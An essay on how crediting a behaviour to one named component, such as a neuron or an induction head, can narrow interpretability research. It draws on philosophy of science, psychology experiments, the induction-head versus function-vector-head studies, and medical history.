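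Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, traces the narrowing to how scientists set up a study when they want to explain a system by its parts. They first divide the world into the system and its environment. Both are too complicated to study in full, so they have to simplify. They can't simplify the system much, because assuming it was uniform and unchanging would leave them no parts to analyse. They can easily assume this about the environment, so they simplify it first and most severely.

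The resulting errors all tend towards underestimating the environment. If experimenters vary the parts one at a time and keep the environment constant, the parts will seem to work independently of it, because no experiment could have shown otherwise. For someone studying a single neuron, the environment includes the prompts and the rest of the model. Arora and colleagues kept the prompts nearly constant when they tested the "say a capital" neuron on very similar questions.

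Wimsatt lists 20 such shortcuts, and two of them apply to naming a single part. One is assuming that a part's function is to do whatever the system fails to do without it. An engine sputters when a spark plug is missing, so by this reasoning spark plugs are "sputter suppressors". Calling a transistor the "Donkey Kong transistor" is the same mistake. The other is assuming that each part has one function and not looking for more after finding it. Biologists took haemoglobin's function to be carrying oxygen, and so were late to discover that one region of it is involved in transporting nitric oxide. By contrast, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan warned in 1916 that when his group called a trait the product of a particular gene, they meant only that the trait was the gene's most conspicuous effect.

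Narrowing can also be productive, as it was in Morgan's own field. The original problem of heredity was to explain both how parents pass on traits and how those traits develop. Morgan's group located genes on chromosomes and explained patterns of inheritance in great detail, without explaining how genes produce traits. Critics objected for years. In 1922 Hermann Muller pointed out that mutations with very different effects on the body were all equally heritable, so inheritance and development had to follow separate causal pathways. Geneticists could then study inheritance alone, and did so with great success, but biologists only began to reunite the two subjects towards the end of the century. Wimsatt accepts replacing a problem with an easier one if researchers acknowledge the change, but he objects when they present their solution as a solution to the original problem.

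### First guesses about location

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) examine how biologists assign functions to particular structures, a practice they call localisation. According to *Dynamics and Decomposition*, a later summary of their account, scientists often begin by crediting a whole activity to a single component. In 1861, for example, Paul Broca credited articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain.

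Fermentation is another of their cases. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells, and he credited this to a single substance, zymase. Biochemists later explained fermentation as a series of reactions, and then as an integrated system, much of it the glycolysis pathway, in which the reactions affect one another. Buchner was wrong to credit one substance, but he was right that chemicals in the juice caused the fermentation, so other researchers knew to study those chemicals.

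Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* describes how a similar first guess widened the search. In 1881 Hermann Munk located basic visual processing at the back of the brain, because damage there impaired vision. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in that region and found that they seemed only to distinguish edges. The rest of visual processing had to happen elsewhere, so researchers looked further forward in the brain and found areas that respond to motion, colour, shape and the identity of objects.

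The main alternative at the time was less helpful because it gave researchers little reason to look for anything more specific. Karl Lashley held that mental abilities beyond basic sensation and movement depended on large general-purpose areas, and that performance fell in proportion to how much tissue was lost. Bechtel still thinks simple localisation needs correcting, because what a brain region does varies substantially with its interactions with other regions. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* similarly defends the strategy as fallible but successful, and denies that crude claims about a single part are typical of it.

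However, Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that some explanations in neuroscience neither divide the system into parts nor assign functions to them. If so, researchers who keep refining a claim about one part could miss the right explanation.

### Why people stop looking

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture published in 1890, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin compared scientists' attachment to their own ideas to a parent's affection for a child. He worried that scientists who have thought of an explanation enjoy the facts that fit it and neglect the ones that don't, usually without noticing.

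He also warned that people who find one real cause tend to be satisfied with it, even if its contribution is minor. His example is the origin of the Great Lakes. Rivers had cut valleys there before the ice age, glaciers then dug them deeper, and the earth's crust sagged beneath them. Each helped to form the lakes, so a geologist who favours any one of them can keep finding good evidence for it and never learn how much the others contributed. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who repeatedly ablates a single neuron can keep finding evidence that it matters and never learn how much other components contribute.

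Chamberlin relied on his experience of scientists, but psychologists have tested a related idea experimentally. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder asked whether explaining makes people overlook exceptions. In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types. They could memorise the type of each vehicle by its unique colour, or find the pattern that one type suited cold climates and the other warm ones. The pattern always held for half of the participants, and had two exceptions in every round of ten for the rest. While studying each vehicle, some participants explained why it might belong to its type, and others said aloud whatever they were thinking.

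When the pattern had exceptions, the people who explained learned more slowly than those who thought aloud. After up to 15 rounds, 52 per cent of the explainers had never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. The explainers were better at learning the features that fitted the pattern but worse at learning the colours, which would have let them sort every vehicle correctly.

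In the second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Explaining made no significant difference when age and personality predicted the answer perfectly. When there were exceptions, explaining led to more errors, especially on the exceptions. This was still true in the fifth and last round, although participants had seen the right answer after every attempt.

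The participants were mostly students learning made-up categories in a single session, whereas scientists can return to an awkward result for years. Williams and colleagues also note that ignoring exceptions can help when the data are noisy. Peters and co-authors argue that scientists, too, overgeneralise by default, but they base this on findings from across cognitive science and don't discuss neural networks. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about interpretability, but they do suggest that exceptions are worth examining. With the "say a capital" neuron, for example, the questions on which steering failed to change the answer are the most likely to show that another component also matters.

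### Intuitions about single neurons

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in 2020 that a focus on single neurons had already misled the field. They thought researchers were relying on intuitions from low-dimensional spaces that fail in thousands of dimensions. For example, most values drawn from a bell curve lie near its centre. But if we draw 1,000 values from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and treat them as the coordinates of a single point, that point will almost always be between 29 and 34 units from the centre.

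People who find high-dimensional systems hard to picture may prefer to study one neuron. According to Leavitt and Morcos, such people then tend to assume that this neuron handles a separate part of the task and is typical of the network. Leavitt and Morcos give the sentiment neuron as one example. Their experiments on selectivity in image classifiers led them to suggest that studying neurons that respond to a single class might be a "red herring".

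Their clearest example of a misleading intuition involves saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced everything a network had learned with random values and found that many methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps looked right because they mostly traced the edges of objects, which people also notice first.

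These cases show that researchers accepted some claims too easily, but they don't show what else researchers would have tested. The evidence about neurons was also mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study of language models in which removing neurons that respond to specific linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. They recommended studying patterns across many neurons, and much later work has done so. But a paper about one direction can also narrow what researchers test.

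### Which heads learn from examples?

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model is likely to continue with "slow". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study from Anthropic, proposed that induction heads are the main source of this ability. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

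The Anthropic team found that in-context learning improved at the point in training when induction heads appeared, and that removing these heads from small models made in-context learning worse. For larger models, they had mainly correlations. In models with two layers of attention heads and nothing else, they also considered a simpler kind of copying head, the only other possible cause they saw.

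They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. If $L$ is the loss, which is higher when predictions are worse, the improvement is

$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Removing most *other* heads increased this number. This could happen if, for example, damage to the model raised the losses from 3.0 and 2.6 to 3.5 and 2.9. The improvement would grow from 0.4 to 0.6, although the model would predict both tokens less well.

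In 2023 two other teams found that some heads carry a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. A researcher can average these heads' outputs over many prompts that demonstrate a task, then add the result while the model processes a prompt without useful examples. The model will then often do the task anyway.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To score each head for induction, they showed the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice. They measured how much attention the head paid, on the second pass, to the token that had come next on the first. To score heads for function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average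 from intact prompts and recorded

$$p(\text{right answer after replacement}) - p(\text{right answer before replacement})$$

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the head scores 0.05.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of attention heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But the scores were related, because in most models the top function-vector heads also ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

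This could have misled earlier researchers. One of the models has 1,024 heads, so about 20 count as function-vector heads. Someone who removes the 10 per cent of heads that rank highest for induction removes about 102, which could include many of those 20. If the model then gets worse at learning from examples, losing the function-vector heads may be the reason.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Without this precaution, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, though less than removing function-vector heads. With it, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while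 removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The result changed when Yin and Steinhardt used Anthropic's measure. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads then mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. They think this difference in measures explains most of the disagreement with earlier work. Induction heads seem to help models predict later tokens in a long text, but it was a mistake to assume that this is the same ability as learning a task from examples.

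The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on right answers in tasks similar but not identical to the final tests, and chose induction heads for their attention patterns on random text. This makes it less surprising that function-vector heads mattered more for right answers. The random baseline may also be imperfectly matched, because the paper doesn't describe excluding function-vector heads from random removal. If those heads weren't excluded, removing a random 20 per cent of heads would remove about a fifth of them, making the baseline more damaging and induction heads look less important.

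Induction heads may also help explain how models acquire the ability to learn from examples, even if large models later rely on them very little. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy at learning from examples began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. To test this explanation, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training and checking how that affects the development of function-vector heads.

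### Did the first claim get in the way?

Some of this history fits Chamberlin's warning. Other researchers removed induction heads, found that models got worse at learning from examples, and took this as support for the claim. The effect was real, but they hadn't checked whether a related kind of head produced it. But the Anthropic team had considered a rival explanation, and other researchers discovered function vectors only about a year after the original claim.

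The history of induction heads shows that researchers can keep crediting a named component with an effect that comes mostly from another. This one case can't show how often naming a component narrows research, or whether researchers would have found function vectors sooner without the claim about induction heads. Researchers could measure narrowing directly by recording which components papers test before and after an influential paper names one, and comparing the results with those for similar behaviours where nobody has named a component. They could also count how many papers that cite such a claim test an alternative.

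The same history supports the opposite view, that a sharp claim about one part speeds up research because it is easy to refute. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, removing them should damage it more than removing other heads does. A claim that many heads contribute would fit almost any result. Researchers have quickly challenged other specific claims too. Within two years of the paper that traced refusal to a single direction, other teams had found several more directions that control refusal, and kinds of refusal that the original direction explains poorly.

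But these challenges mostly proposed the same type of component as the original claim. The main alternatives to the refusal direction were other directions, and the main alternative to induction heads was another kind of attention head. A specific claim may therefore lead researchers to test alternatives of the same type more than it leads them to question whether that type is the right one.

### Ulcers and Alzheimer's disease

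Medicine has examples of both outcomes. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was the main cause. If they were right, a short course of antibiotics should stop most ulcers from coming back, and trials confirmed that it did. Most infected people never get an ulcer, so the bacterium isn't the whole explanation. But once doctors could identify the ulcers it caused, the others were easier to study, and researchers found that many of those were caused by painkillers such as aspirin.

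The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease is more controversial. Since the early 1990s, it has held that the disease begins with a build-up of amyloid beta, a protein fragment. Many drugs that target amyloid failed in trials. Critics say that funders and journals favoured the hypothesis anyway and neglected alternatives such as inflammation and infection. Defenders point to rare mutations that affect amyloid and cause the disease early in life, and say that patients in the failed trials may have received treatment too late. In trials reported in 2022 and 2023, two antibodies that clear amyloid slowed patients' decline modestly. This is evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease, but nobody knows whether a more varied research programme would have found something better.

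An important difference is that the ulcer hypothesis was easier to test than the Alzheimer's one. Antibiotics work within weeks, and it is fairly clear whether an ulcer has come back. Alzheimer's trials take years, and a failure can mean that the hypothesis is wrong, that the drug is poor or that treatment came too late. Ablation experiments are quick and cheap, so a mistaken claim about a component should be easier to correct than one about Alzheimer's. But an ablation that has no effect can be as ambiguous as a failed drug trial, because another component may have taken over.

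### Giving rivals a fair test

One remedy is to state a rival hypothesis in advance. Leavitt and Morcos show how by improving a hypothesis in stages. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN means deep neural network), which no experiment could refute because "foundation" is too vague. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but they could exist without mattering. Predicting that accuracy will fall when a researcher removes them is better still.

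Their strongest version also specifies where accuracy should fall and by how much. If neurons that respond to curves matter, removing them should impair the network on images of round objects, and removing the more selective ones should do more damage. If the rival hypothesis is right and the network relies more on patterns spread across neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing any single neuron. This is a much better test, but it needs a further control. There are infinitely many directions and a limited number of neurons, so searching for the most damaging direction unfairly favours the rival hypothesis.

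Random baselines are another common remedy. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a careful version, which compares removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer with removing the same number of random heads from that layer. This rules out that removing any heads at those depths would do equal damage, but not that another specific group of heads is responsible, because a random sample will rarely include many of them. In Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones, and only the comparison that spared function-vector heads revealed the problem. Comparing a trained model with randomly initialised ones has a similar limit.

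Wimsatt recommends countering the habit of simplifying the environment by drawing the system's boundary in different places and comparing the results. A researcher could study one attention head alone, then together with the heads it interacts with, and then on a wider range of prompts. If the head's apparent function changes each time, the first boundary was probably too narrow.

All these remedies take extra work and make results harder to present. Chamberlin admitted that it is difficult to express several lines of thought at once, and that students would rather hear that glaciers scooped out the Great Lakes than work out how much each cause contributed. Researchers also can't test a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. In 2022, nobody could have listed function-vector heads as an alternative to induction heads, because they hadn't been described yet. But researchers can report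 the prompts on which their component fails to explain the behaviour, which helps others start looking for a rival.
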